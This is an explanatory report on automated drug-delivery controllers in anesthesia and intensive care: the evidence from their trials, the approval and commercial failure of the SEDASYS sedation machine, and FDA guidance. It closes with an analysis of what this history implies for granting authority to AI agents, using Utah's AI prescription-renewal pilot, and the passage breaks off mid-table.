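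This result is fragile. The groups had somewhat different scores before surgery, and the difference was no longer significant at either point after the researchers adjusted for that. Separate tests of memory and of the ability to suppress an automatic response showed no difference. Time spent with BIS below 40 correlated with cognitive decline, but the correlation (0.22) accounts for only about 5% of the variation between patients. In *Impact of Closed loop Anesthesia on Cognitive Function*, a reply to critics, Joosten and colleagues agreed that their results could mean automation had no effect on cognition.

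Even a real benefit would be hard to attribute to steadier BIS, because automation also changed the patients' fluids and breathing. Three of the investigators managed every automated case, while other anesthesiologists managed the manual ones. Some of the team had financial interests in the technology, including a founder of a company that develops the anesthetic controller.

A much larger trial tested whether BIS guidance itself improves outcomes. Researchers at 21 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 6,982 patients aged 65 or over to anesthesia guided by BIS or to routine care, in which the anesthesiologist couldn't see the score. After one year, 10.2% of the BIS group and 10.0% of the routine group had died. Complications within 30 days were equally common in both groups.

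Average BIS in the trial was 47 with guidance and 46 without it, so the anesthesiologists reached nearly the same depth by clinical judgment. With so little difference between the groups, the trial doesn't show that depth is unimportant. A patient who spends half an operation at 30 and half at 64 also averages 47, so a closed loop might still help by reducing such swings. But the trial suggests that a large benefit is less likely than it would be if anesthesiologists routinely gave far too much anesthetic.

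The evidence on cognition is also weak. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Anesthesia Guided by Bispectral Index* found better short-term and visual memory three to five days after BIS-guided anesthesia, but the advantage had disappeared by three to five months. *Effects of EEG-guided anesthetic depth monitoring on delirium incidence* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) pooled trials and found that monitoring brain activity did not significantly reduce delirium in elderly patients. Time in the BIS range is therefore a weaker stand-in for patients' health than time in the glucose range. High glucose itself damages the body, whereas BIS is a score calculated from brain signals, and using it to guide anesthesia has not reliably improved patients' outcomes.

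### What the anesthesiologist still does

Liu and colleagues argue that automation frees the anesthesiologist to focus on other things. CONCERT-CL adjusted propofol about 32 times an hour, which no one could do by hand for long. But anesthesiologists in the manual group made only about 7 adjustments an hour, so the system saved its users about one adjustment every nine minutes. They probably also spent less effort watching BIS, but the trial did not measure this.

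Closed-loop systems leave much of the work to the anesthesiologist, who decides whether the patient is fit for surgery, inserts the breathing tube, chooses the drugs and targets, and replaces empty syringes. In the CONCERT-CL trial, about a third of the automated group needed treatment for their blood pressure, and 11 of 89 patients lost more than half a liter of blood. In the Brussels trial, anesthesiologists still chose the drugs to raise blood pressure and could give extra fluid for sudden bleeding. A drop in blood pressure may call for less propofol, more fluid or a conversation with the surgeon, and a controller that receives only BIS lacks the information to determine which.

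Automation also creates work that requires its own training. Only three people in the Brussels department had learned to run all three controllers at once. If the automation fails, someone must take over within minutes, know roughly how much drug is in the patient, and judge whether the monitor or the patient has changed. Experts can do this while running a study, but the trials were too small and too closely supervised to show how well a less experienced or less attentive anesthesiologist would cope.

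### What regulators have allowed

By 2016, TCI of anesthetic drugs was approved around the world except in the United States, according to *Target-Controlled Infusions* (2016). Permission for closed loops has been much narrower. Health Canada, the French medicines agency and the Italian health ministry each authorized studies of the systems developed in their countries, but not routine hospital use. Van Heusden and colleagues wrote in 2014 that no closed-loop anesthesia system was on sale, and Spataru and colleagues still called the technology a research tool in their meta-analysis of trials up to November 2022.

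Companies in China and India have since built more compact products. Sir Ganga Ram Hospital describes the single-unit CLADS, made by Clarity Medical in Punjab, as available, but availability for a trial doesn't establish that regulators have cleared it for routine surgery. In the United States, the FDA's *Product Classification* database includes a type of machine that gives a drug and uses feedback from the patient to control the depth of sedation. It was intended for lighter sedation during procedures such as endoscopy, not for general anesthesia.

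## Why did an approved sedation machine fail?

Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed the SEDASYS sedation machine to give propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy. In these procedures a doctor passes a camera into the bowel or down the throat, usually while the patient is drowsy but can still respond. A gastroenterologist and a nurse could use SEDASYS without an anesthesiologist at the bedside. FDA approved it in May 2013, and Johnson & Johnson announced in March 2016 that it was leaving the business.

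Clinics could already sedate these patients with midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl, which a nurse gives on the doctor's orders. Propofol wears off faster, but a little too much can cause general anesthesia or stop the patient's breathing, and it has no antidote. Its US label therefore reserves it for people trained in general anesthesia who are not also performing the procedure. Gastroenterologists petitioned FDA to remove that restriction, but the agency refused in August 2010, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2010). SEDASYS offered another way for teams without that training to use the drug.

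### A machine that could only turn the drug down

According to FDA's summary of the evidence, the machine monitored blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. To test responsiveness, it played a spoken prompt and vibrated a handset, which the patient had to squeeze. A slow or missing squeeze suggested that sedation was too deep. If a patient couldn't hear or grip, the nurse checked for a response and entered the result.

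The clinician chose the starting rate, up to 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The software calculated an initial loading dose, gave it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. If the patient's blood oxygen fell, it responded in steps:

| Blood oxygen saturation | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Below 96% | Raises the oxygen supply to 8 liters a minute, from a usual 2 |
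| 92% | Sounds a caution alarm and pauses propofol, then restarts it at a lower rate once oxygen recovers |
| 88% | Raises the oxygen supply to 12 liters a minute |
| 85% | Sounds a warning alarm and stops propofol until a clinician restarts it |

Weak breathing also triggered the caution alarm, and a longer pause in breathing stopped the drug. Abnormal heart rate or blood pressure set off an alarm but did not change the dose, because propofol might not be the cause.

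The software could lower or stop the infusion, but only a clinician could raise it. For this reason, *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2017) says the machine was not a closed loop, although other writers call it one. It was limited in the same way as the early insulin pumps that could only withhold insulin. A false alarm would leave the patient too lightly sedated, which is unpleasant but much less dangerous than oversedation.

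The design restricted the clinician far less than it restricted the software. Clinicians had to wait three minutes between rate increases, but they could also press a button for an extra dose every 90 seconds. For someone weighing 70 kg, the highest starting rate was about 5 mg a minute, and one press added 17.5 mg in about 14 seconds. According to FDA, only the 90-second wait could block this dose. The machine gave a warning if the patient had stopped breathing, but it still allowed the dose. Lin and colleagues contradict FDA, writing that poor breathing did block extra doses. Clinicians used the button in 77% of the colonoscopies in the main trial, and it supplied 27% of the propofol.

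### What the trial of 1,000 patients found

Ethicon handed over control in stages. In two early studies with 96 patients, an anesthesiologist first operated the machine, and then a gastroenterologist and nurse operated it with an anesthesiologist present. The main trial, in 2007, had no anesthesiologist.

Researchers at eight centers randomly assigned 496 patients to SEDASYS and 504 to an opioid plus midazolam or a similar sedative. Nurses without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs in both groups. The main outcome combined how often, how far and for how long blood oxygen fell below 90%. For example, 40 seconds at 85% would score 200, which is 40 seconds multiplied by the five-point shortfall.

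| | Colonoscopy, SEDASYS | Colonoscopy, usual sedation | Upper endoscopy, SEDASYS | Upper endoscopy, usual sedation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 7.0 minutes |
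| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 77 |

The low-oxygen score was clearly better with SEDASYS in colonoscopy, but the difference in upper endoscopy could have been due to chance. Pauses in breathing were about equally common in both groups, so the machine does not seem to have prevented them. It probably kept oxygen levels up partly by increasing the oxygen supply. The faster recovery could be due to propofol as much as to the machine, and the doctors knew which drug they were using when they rated their satisfaction.

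Sedation went deeper than intended in 12 patients with SEDASYS and 5 with usual sedation. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but the dispute over approval came to center on it.

### Rejection and a second review

On May 28, 2009, the FDA's outside advisers voted 8–2 to recommend approval with conditions. They wanted one trained person whose only job was to watch the patient and the machine, and they asked for airway training, a controlled launch and a study after approval. They also voted 6–4 for an age limit of 70, which the FDA did not adopt.

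The American Society of Anesthesiologists had already argued against the machine. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists its objections: too little safety data, limits on how well the machine could measure oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. The last objection is the strongest because, although the software could stop the infusion, someone still had to open the patient's airway or help them breathe until the drug wore off.

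FDA rejected the application in February 2010, and the society supported the decision. FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System; Ethicon Endo-Surgery, Incorporated's Petition for Review* (2011) describes both sides of the appeal. The agency's device center worried that five SEDASYS patients had gone into general anesthesia, compared with one in the other group, and that no study had tested the proposed training. Ethicon replied that the five episodes were brief, that none of those patients stopped breathing or had low oxygen, and that the trial itself had shown the training worked.

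Ethicon was right that nobody in the SEDASYS group came to serious harm. But with only 496 patients in that group, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 165, which would be far too high for a routine screening test.

They also disagreed about the comparison group. Ethicon had compared SEDASYS with midazolam, the sedative it expected the machine to replace, while FDA wanted a comparison with propofol given by people trained in general anesthesia. Ethicon's trial could show whether patients did better than with midazolam, but not whether a nurse with the machine was as safe as an anesthesiologist, which was the more important question for clinics hoping to save an anesthesiologist's fee. According to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative* in Becker's ASC Review, Johnson & Johnson complained that FDA had never suggested such a control group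 before the rejection, even though the two sides had met six times before the first human studies under FDA's trial rules.

A panel was due to hear Ethicon's appeal on December 14, 2011. Ethicon withdrew the appeal about two weeks earlier, and in return FDA agreed to review the application again, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J's Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports. FDA approved the application on May 3, 2013, more than five years after Ethicon applied.

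FDA based its approval on the same 2007 trial, but the arrangements for human backup had changed. An independent society of anesthesia experts had developed a training course with simulated emergencies, and Ethicon accepted a rule that an anesthesia professional must be on site and immediately available. The approval covered adults who were healthy or had only mild disease, and it required that the person managing sedation take no part in the procedure.

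Two further studies would help decide whether FDA could lift the on-site rule. The first would enroll 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would keep the rule in place. The second would enroll 7,430 patients and count how often an anesthesia professional had to rescue a patient. The rule would stay if there were two rescues, or just one if poor training was to blame. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a study of that size would have about seven rescues on average.

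### How it worked in one Seattle clinic

*Case study*, by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US government agency, dates the launch of SEDASYS to October 13, 2014. Virginia Mason, a medical center in Seattle, had started using the machine the month before and became its main American user. By December, the center was using it for almost all low-risk outpatient endoscopies.

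Lin and colleagues report on 2,677 colonoscopies there in the first year. Patients left the recovery room after an average of 31 minutes, compared with 46 for those who had midazolam and fentanyl the year before. Two patients briefly needed breathing support through a mask. One doctor called an anesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to intervene.

Sedation was harder in upper endoscopy than in colonoscopy. *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* (Lin, La Selva and colleagues, 2019) reports that 6 of 926 patients needed mask ventilation, about nine times the rate in colonoscopy. Another 15 became markedly agitated because sedation was too light.

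These results are encouraging, but several investigators were paid consultants to the SEDASYS business. The investigators also had no complication records for the earlier patients, so they couldn't show that the machine was safer than the sedation it replaced.

### Why so few hospitals bought it

By mid-2015 only four hospitals were using SEDASYS, according to Gizmodo Australia. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) had announced a limited introduction, which partly explains the low number. But adoption was also slow over the following months.

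Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System* reports that the company said it was withdrawing the machine to invest in faster-growing products. About a month earlier, it had announced about 3,000 job cuts in its medical device business, where sales had fallen 2.9% in the first nine months of 2015 (BioWorld (2016)). The restructuring helps explain why Johnson & Johnson didn't wait longer for the machine's sales to improve, but not why they were poor. Explanations for the poor sales are largely inference, because commentators have not produced a survey of hospitals that considered the machine and turned it down.

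Many accounts blame anesthesiologists, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists' opposition to the machine is well documented. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) attributes slow adoption partly to the society's campaign, and says the society backed down once the machine was limited to routine procedures such as colonoscopy. That sequence is doubtful, because Ethicon's original 2008 application already covered only colonoscopy and upper endoscopy in relatively healthy adults. *ASA Releases Guidance on Sedation Using SEDASYS System*, in Becker's ASC Review, reports that the society later issued guidance on bringing the machine into practice.

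Anesthesiologists were divided over the machine. Steven Shafer, a prominent Stanford anesthesiologist, chaired the panel that guided its development (KevinMD, 2013). Anesthesiologists stood to lose income if the machine succeeded, which is a reason to examine their safety arguments carefully but doesn't make the arguments wrong. FDA had reached some of the same conclusions from the trial data.

A shortage of eligible patients is a weaker explanation. Johnson & Johnson estimated that 15 million Americans were candidates for these procedures. Many would have been too ill for SEDASYS, but four hospitals could hardly have treated all the rest.

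*Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) gives three technical reasons: the machine could only reduce the dose, it was too slow for busy endoscopy units, and moderate sedation satisfied neither patients nor doctors. The point about speed fits the Seattle figures for upper endoscopy. The procedure took less than seven minutes on average, while the loading dose took three minutes and any fentanyl had to be given three minutes before that. The same wait is shorter relative to a 22-minute colonoscopy.

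Doctors in the trial preferred SEDASYS to midazolam by a wide margin. The complaint about light sedation is consistent with that result, because a doctor whose patients normally lie still under deep sedation from an anesthesiologist would have found SEDASYS a step down.

Payment is probably the most important explanation. SEDASYS cost about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist, according to Robohub (2013). But when an insurer pays the anesthesiologist separately, the saving goes to the insurer, while the clinic has to pay for the machine. Lin and colleagues say that American clinics had strong financial incentives to keep using anesthesiologists. They expected this to change if insurers began paying one fixed sum for the whole colonoscopy, since the clinic could then keep what it saved. The on-site rule also made SEDASYS less attractive, because a clinic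 with no anesthesia professional in the building had to provide one before it could use a machine meant to reduce the need for them.

SEDASYS was an added cost for clinics that still used midazolam. Virginia Mason saved about $14,000 a month in recovery-room overtime, but the published fee would have come to $45,000 a month at roughly 300 procedures. The overtime savings alone would not have covered the fee, though faster recovery may also have let the clinic treat more patients.

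A recall is one possible cause that gets little attention. In May 2015, during the machine's first year of sales, Ethicon began a Class I recall because some users were cleaning the control unit with methods not listed in the instructions, which damaged its plastic (ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*). The recall may have put buyers off, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

In late 2016, Virginia Mason switched to ordinary programmable infusion pumps. A nurse and the gastroenterologist controlled the propofol, following the same dosing and safety rules. The staff now had to apply rules themselves that the software had enforced, and they no longer had a device that FDA had approved for teams like theirs. But they could still offer propofol without an anesthesiologist at the bedside, as they had wanted to do with SEDASYS. They had treated more than 200 patients this way by the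 time Lin and colleagues wrote their report.

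## What may a controller do in intensive care?

Patients in intensive care often need drugs and fluids that staff adjust day and night. In trials, controllers have taken over some of this work, mostly during or just after major surgery and for a few hours at a time. They can adjust the dose of a blood-pressure drug without staff approval, but the largest insulin trials used software that recommends a dose, which a nurse must then confirm.

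### Holding blood pressure

After major surgery or during a severe infection, blood vessels can relax so much that blood pressure falls too low to supply the kidneys and heart. Norepinephrine narrows the vessels and raises the pressure. Staff choose a target for mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, and adjust the drug's infusion rate by hand. For septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low pressure, guidelines recommend a target of 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg).

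Norepinephrine is easier to automate than insulin. It acts within a minute or two and wears off within minutes, and a catheter in an artery measures pressure continuously. Two terms of the PID formula, rewritten as a change from the previous dose, give a simple rule:

change in rate = A × (target − current pressure) − B × (rise in pressure since the last reading)

Suppose A and B are both 0.1, the target is 85, and a patient on 4 micrograms a minute has a steady pressure of 73. The controller adds 1.2 micrograms a minute. At the next reading, pressure has risen by 6, to 79, so the two terms cancel and the rate stays at 5.2 while the drug takes effect. If pressure then reaches 83, the controller lowers the rate by 0.2, which helps prevent an overshoot.

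*Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomized trials that compared automated vasopressor control with manual adjustment. In five trials with 176 patients, automation increased the share of time spent in the target range by 34 percentage points, or about 41 minutes in a two-hour period. The share of time with low blood pressure fell by 18 points, or about 22 minutes.

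The largest trial covered the first two hours in intensive care after high-risk abdominal surgery. Its 53 patients had a blood pressure target of 80 to 90 mmHg. The median patient spent 1% of the time below 80 when the controller adjusted the drug and 26% when nurses did. But the median time below 65 was zero in both groups, so the controller mostly prevented mild shortfalls.

These trials were too small and short to show whether patients benefit. Three of them reported major complications, and their pooled result is compatible with anything from an 85% reduction in complications to more than a tripling. Stays in intensive care were about the same length in both groups. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues describe the pooled evidence as entirely from surgical settings, although it includes 18 people with severe brain injuries. The evidence contains very little about the patients who stay in intensive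 care longest.

One older trial in septic shock used a fuzzy-logic controller to wean 19 patients off norepinephrine, while doctors weaned another 20 at their own discretion. According to *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, the median duration of shock was 28.5 hours with the controller and 57.5 hours without it. A strict weaning schedule without a computer might have achieved part of this large difference. The controller group did not spend more days out of intensive care.

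The pressure reading can also be wrong. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (2026) warns that the quality and delay of the signal directly affect the margin of safety. For example, the sensor on an arterial line must be level with the heart. If it slips 10 cm lower, the fluid in the tubing adds about 7 mmHg to the reading. A controller with a target of 70 mmHg will then hold the true pressure at about 63 while the monitor shows 70. A trial that calculates time in target from the same sensor would count this period as in target.

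### Deciding whether to give more fluid

Low blood pressure can also mean the patient has lost blood or fluid. More fluid helps only if the heart responds by pumping more, and too much can build up in the lungs. As with insulin, staff can't quickly remove fluid once it has been given.

A fluid controller can give a small dose to test whether the heart responds. Suppose it gives 100 ml and the heart's output per beat (the stroke volume) rises from 60 to 68 ml, or 13%. The heart has responded, so the controller gives another 100 ml. If stroke volume then rises only to 70 ml, or 3%, the controller stops giving fluid and keeps monitoring stroke volume.

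It can also estimate the response before giving anything. Each breath from a ventilator briefly changes how much blood returns to the heart, and the effect is larger in a patient who is short of fluid:

stroke volume variation = (largest − smallest stroke volume during a breath) ÷ average

Stroke volume variation is the difference between the largest and smallest stroke volumes divided by their mean, so a swing between 54 and 66 ml is a variation of 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. In *Closed-loop assisted versus manual goal-directed fluid therapy during high-risk abdominal surgery*, Rinehart, Lilot and colleagues (2015) set out to measure how long patients stayed at or below 12%, the level at which they considered a patient to no longer need fluid. The measure works best with regular ventilator breaths and a regular heartbeat, and is less reliable for the many intensive care patients who breathe on their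 own.

Speed is probably the main advantage of automation here. In *Fluid resuscitation based on dynamic predictors of fluid responsiveness*, Rinehart, Alexander and colleagues (2011) had 20 anesthesiologists treat a simulated patient who lost two liters of blood in 20 minutes. A week later the same doctors repeated the case, but without their knowledge, their fluid orders had no effect and a controller managed the fluids instead. Fluid treatment began significantly earlier with the controller, both in these sessions and when the controller ran without a doctor. However, the researchers were testing their own algorithm, and real bleeding is less predictable than in the simulation.

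Trials in patients have often automated more than one treatment. In one trial that Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues pooled, a controller adjusted norepinephrine while separate software guided staff in giving small test volumes of fluid. The 38 patients had less hypotension with this combination than with manual care, but the trial can't show how much the fluid software contributed.

*The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* reports a randomized trial from Japan in which automatic fluid treatment was non-inferior to an anesthesiologist's. In both groups, a machine also controlled the three main anesthetic drugs and gave a drug to raise blood pressure if it fell below 65. The patients were fairly healthy and their surgeons expected them to lose no more than a liter of blood, so the result is weak evidence about intensive care.

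### Insulin with a nurse in the loop

Critical illness often raises glucose, even in people without diabetes. With nurse-confirmed software, unlike the fully automatic Nikkiso bedside machine, a nurse takes a blood sample, reads the recommended insulin dose and accepts or overrides it. The dose may change only every two or three hours, but the nurse can catch a mistaken dose before the pump delivers it.

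*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of one such program, LOGIC-Insulin, in 1,550 patients at three hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands. The program predicts glucose from the patient's condition, earlier insulin, nutrition and steroid drugs, and also recommends when to take the next blood sample. Median time in the target range was 67% with the software and 47% when nurses chose the doses. Severe hypoglycemia (below 40 mg/dL) affected about 1% of patients in both groups, and deaths within 90 days were also about equal.

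The software improved glucose control least in Leuven, where it was developed and where nurses already kept average glucose in range. It also gave nurses more work, since they took about ten blood samples a day instead of eight.

Nurses followed more than 98% of the recommendations. They made 147 major changes to the dose, and the researchers judged only 14 of these justified, including two meant to avoid low glucose. These figures suggest that confirming each dose seldom prevented a mistake. But nurses also supplied accurate blood measurements and entered changes in nutrition, and the trial did not test what would happen without them. We also can't tell from the acceptance rate whether nurses checked the advice and found it good or had stopped checking. To find out, researchers would have to insert bad advice in a simulation and count how often nurses caught it.

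### Does holding the target help?

Three large trials tested whether critically ill patients benefit from near-normal glucose. The table shows their targets in mg/dL.

| Trial | Patients | Tight target | Comparison group | Deaths, tight and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, 2001 | 1,548 | 80–110 | Insulin only above 215, then 180–200 | 4.6% and 8.0%, in intensive care |
| NICE-SUGAR, 2009 | 6,104 | 81–108 | 180 or less | 27.5% and 24.9%, within 90 days |
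| TGC-fast, 2023 | 9,230 | 80–110 | Insulin only above 215 | 10.5% and 10.1%, within 90 days |

The Leuven trial, in a surgical unit, seemed to show that tight control saved lives. The benefit came from patients who stayed in intensive care for more than five days, whose death rate there fell from 20.2% to 10.6%.

NICE-SUGAR, a much larger international trial, found the opposite. *Intensive versus conventional glucose control in critically ill patients* (2009) reports that tight control caused about one extra death for every 38 patients. Severe hypoglycemia affected 6.8% of the tight-control group and 0.5% of the conventional-control group. Either near-normal glucose was a bad target, or hospitals had maintained it so poorly that episodes of low glucose caused the harm.

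Nutrition may also explain why some early trials found a benefit from tight glucose control and NICE-SUGAR did not. Those trials fed patients through a vein from the start, which raises glucose, but NICE-SUGAR did not, according to *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the protocol for TGC-fast. TGC-fast withheld such feeding for a week in both groups and used LOGIC-Insulin for tight control.

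This time the hospitals kept glucose close to the target. Median morning glucose was 107 mg/dL with tight control, and only 1.0% of patients had severe hypoglycemia, compared with 0.7% without it. Patients under tight control still did not leave intensive care sooner or survive more often. The results are compatible with anything from about 0.8 percentage points fewer deaths to 1.6 points more. Severe kidney injury and liver problems seemed less common with tight control, but these were two of eight secondary outcomes and the differences could be due to chance.

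Better dosing did not make the target worth pursuing. It may have removed the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR, but the trials differed in too many ways to be sure. TGC-fast also does not show that very high glucose is harmless, because the comparison group's median glucose was only 140. *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction* notes that current guidelines recommend 140 to 180.

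Blood pressure may present the same problem. *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) summarizes four trials with 3,873 patients whose blood vessels had relaxed too much. Higher targets raised deaths within 28 days by 3.4 percentage points, though deaths within 90 days did not differ. A meta-analysis described by ReachMD found that higher targets during surgery did not significantly reduce kidney injury. The norepinephrine controller that kept patients' pressure above 80 mmHg may therefore have prevented drops in pressure that would have done no harm. Time in target measures how well a controller maintains its target, so a separate trial is needed to show whether that target is good for patients.

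### When two controllers treat one patient

Propofol lowers blood pressure as well as consciousness. Suppose one controller adjusts propofol to hold the brain-activity score (BIS) at 50, and another adjusts norepinephrine to hold blood pressure steady. The surgeon makes an incision and BIS rises, so the first controller gives more propofol, which lowers pressure by 8 mmHg. If each extra microgram of norepinephrine per minute raises pressure by 4 mmHg, the second controller adds 2 micrograms per minute.

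When the painful part of the operation ends, the first controller cuts the propofol. Blood pressure then rises to 8 mmHg above target until the second controller removes the extra norepinephrine. Both controllers have worked as designed, but each has disturbed the variable the other controls. With some combinations of delays in their responses, the swings can grow.

Engineers can make one controller respond more slowly than the other, or send the propofol rate to the blood pressure controller so it can compensate before pressure falls. In the Brussels trial, three anesthetic controllers ran independently, with an anesthesiologist present to notice conflicts.

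A controller can also hide a problem that it isn't designed to treat. If a patient is bleeding internally, a norepinephrine controller can keep blood pressure normal by steadily raising the dose, so the low-pressure alarm doesn't sound. A nurse adjusting the drug by hand would notice the repeated increases. The FDA warns of this effect in its 2023 guidance and recommends that devices show current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

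Research on systems that run several control loops at once is still at an early stage. *Fully automated life support* notes that many existing systems control only one variable, and describes a pilot study in healthy pigs, which are much easier to keep stable than people in septic shock.

### What FDA asks manufacturers to show

The recommendations in FDA's guidance are not binding. The guidance relies heavily on IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing these controllers. The standard covers how manufacturers should specify a controller's response, including how fast it reaches a new target and how far it overshoots. If the target blood pressure rises from 65 to 75 mmHg and the patient's pressure peaks at 79, the overshoot is 4 mmHg, or 40% of the intended change.

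FDA sorts the causes of harm into three groups:

- Patient hazards include differences between people, changes in one person's response over time, and the effects of other treatments, including other controllers. Manufacturers should also identify what clinicians normally consider that the device can't measure.
- Device hazards include noisy or drifting sensors, lost connections, cyberattacks and pumps that deliver the wrong amount. A sensor that is accurate enough for a bedside monitor may not be accurate enough to control a drug.
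- Use hazards include automation bias, complacency and the other effects of a passive role described earlier.

Even rules taken from good clinical practice need new evidence. The FDA gives the example of a dosing table that researchers tested with hourly adjustments. A controller that applies the same table more often could have different effects, because the patient may not have responded fully to the last change.

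Fallback is difficult with norepinephrine because stopping the drug could make blood pressure collapse within minutes. The FDA gives the example of a device that loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues delivery at a predetermined rate. The user then needs to know why the device switched, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment given in the meantime. Manufacturers also have to consider how long the user will take to respond.

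FDA accepts combinations of bench tests, computer simulations, animal studies and clinical trials. Simulations can be fully virtual, like those used to test insulin controllers, or "hardware-in-the-loop", in which the real device treats a simulated patient. Using the real device can expose delays and faults that a virtual pump would not have. Manufacturers should check the patient model against data they didn't use to build it. Otherwise a controller could pass because the test was built on the same mistaken assumptions as the controller.

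Animal studies should address risks that other tests can't, and manufacturers have to justify their choice of animal. But *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* argues that limited animal and clinical data may not test a controller thoroughly enough.

The guidance covers trials in people less thoroughly. Lenz (2022) noted in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that clinical testing was not a major focus of the draft. The final version makes no specific recommendations for clinical studies because the devices vary so much. That is reasonable for general guidance, but it is a serious gap after the glucose trials, because bench tests that show a controller reaches its target cannot show whether patients do better at that target.

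FDA is more demanding about the human backup. If the instructions rely on a user to recognize danger and intervene, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this protects patients adequately. Those tests may have to take place in a real ward. Training may also need to include practice sessions in which users experience complacency and failed alarms.

The guidance explicitly leaves out specific recommendations on machine learning. Under it, manufacturers should discuss such designs with the agency and describe the model, how they trained it, and how well the training and test data represent the intended patients. The guidance doesn't include a method for showing that a learned controller will stay safe in situations missing from those data.

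### What the anesthesiologists wanted

Companies and doctors commented on FDA's 2021 draft guidance. According to Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, GE asked FDA to add sensor drift to the list of risks, Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure, and FDA added both.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists suggested grading devices by how robust their sensors are and how observable the system is. This would separate, for example, a controller that measures arterial pressure directly from one that infers pain from heart rate. The final guidance recommends that manufacturers examine the same kinds of weakness, but it doesn't grade devices by them.

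ASA also argued that operating rooms are a particularly safe place for closed-loop devices because an anesthesia provider is always present. That argument is sound for operating rooms but weaker in intensive care. In the hospitals that Dubois and colleagues studied, each nurse looked after two or three patients, so a controller could fail while the nurse was at another bed.

### What hospitals can use in 2026

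FDA lists systems that adjust fluids or blood-pressure drugs among its examples of closed-loop technology, but each device still needs its own review. The published evidence for automatic delivery of norepinephrine and fluids comes from research studies, and Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues call for larger trials to establish whether patients benefit.

Insulin software that has a nurse confirm the dose is further along in clinical use. Dubois and colleagues reported that, by 2017, a growing number of intensive care units were using programs such as EndoTool and STAR.

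## What does this history imply for giving authority to AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses and takes actions to complete a task, using software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. Its user can approve every action, some actions or none. The argument that insulin devices are a precedent for agents has six premises. It is an inference from the history of the devices, and FDA has not taken this position.

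| Premise | Insulin systems | Agents that use tools |
|---|---|---|
| The system measures the outcome it controls | Glucose, every few minutes | Fails for most tasks |
| It takes one narrow action, under a hard cap | Insulin, up to a maximum rate or dose | Partly holds |
| It has a safe state to return to | Usually a preset basal rate | Partly holds |
| It keeps a full log | Commands, confirmations, faults and alarms | Mostly holds |
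| A named person has a defined role | The wearer announces meals and handles failures | Partly holds |
| Permission widens after evidence at each stage | Withholding insulin came before adding it | Fails if the model keeps changing |

The closest medical case is a pilot in Utah that lets a chatbot renew prescriptions. The chatbot has a narrower job than most agents, so a premise that is weak for it will usually be weaker for other agents.

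### Utah's AI prescription renewals

The telehealth company Doctronic began the pilot in January 2026. Utah law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a licensing agency can agree to waive specific state rules for one company for a limited time.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out the steps for renewing a prescription by software. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle, and the software checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The software may not start a new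 drug or change a dose.

The original list of drugs the chatbot could renew had about 190 drugs and excluded controlled substances. Doctronic also left out all injectables, co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so the chatbot can't renew insulin. But the list included glipizide and glimepiride, diabetes tablets that can also cause low blood sugar.

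Utah has since approved other pilots. Legion Health's pilot handles psychiatric refills, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets numerical requirements for it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's pilot issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. All three pilots start with physicians checking every decision.

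| Pilot | Physician approves before the prescription goes out | Physician reviews every decision afterwards | Later checks |
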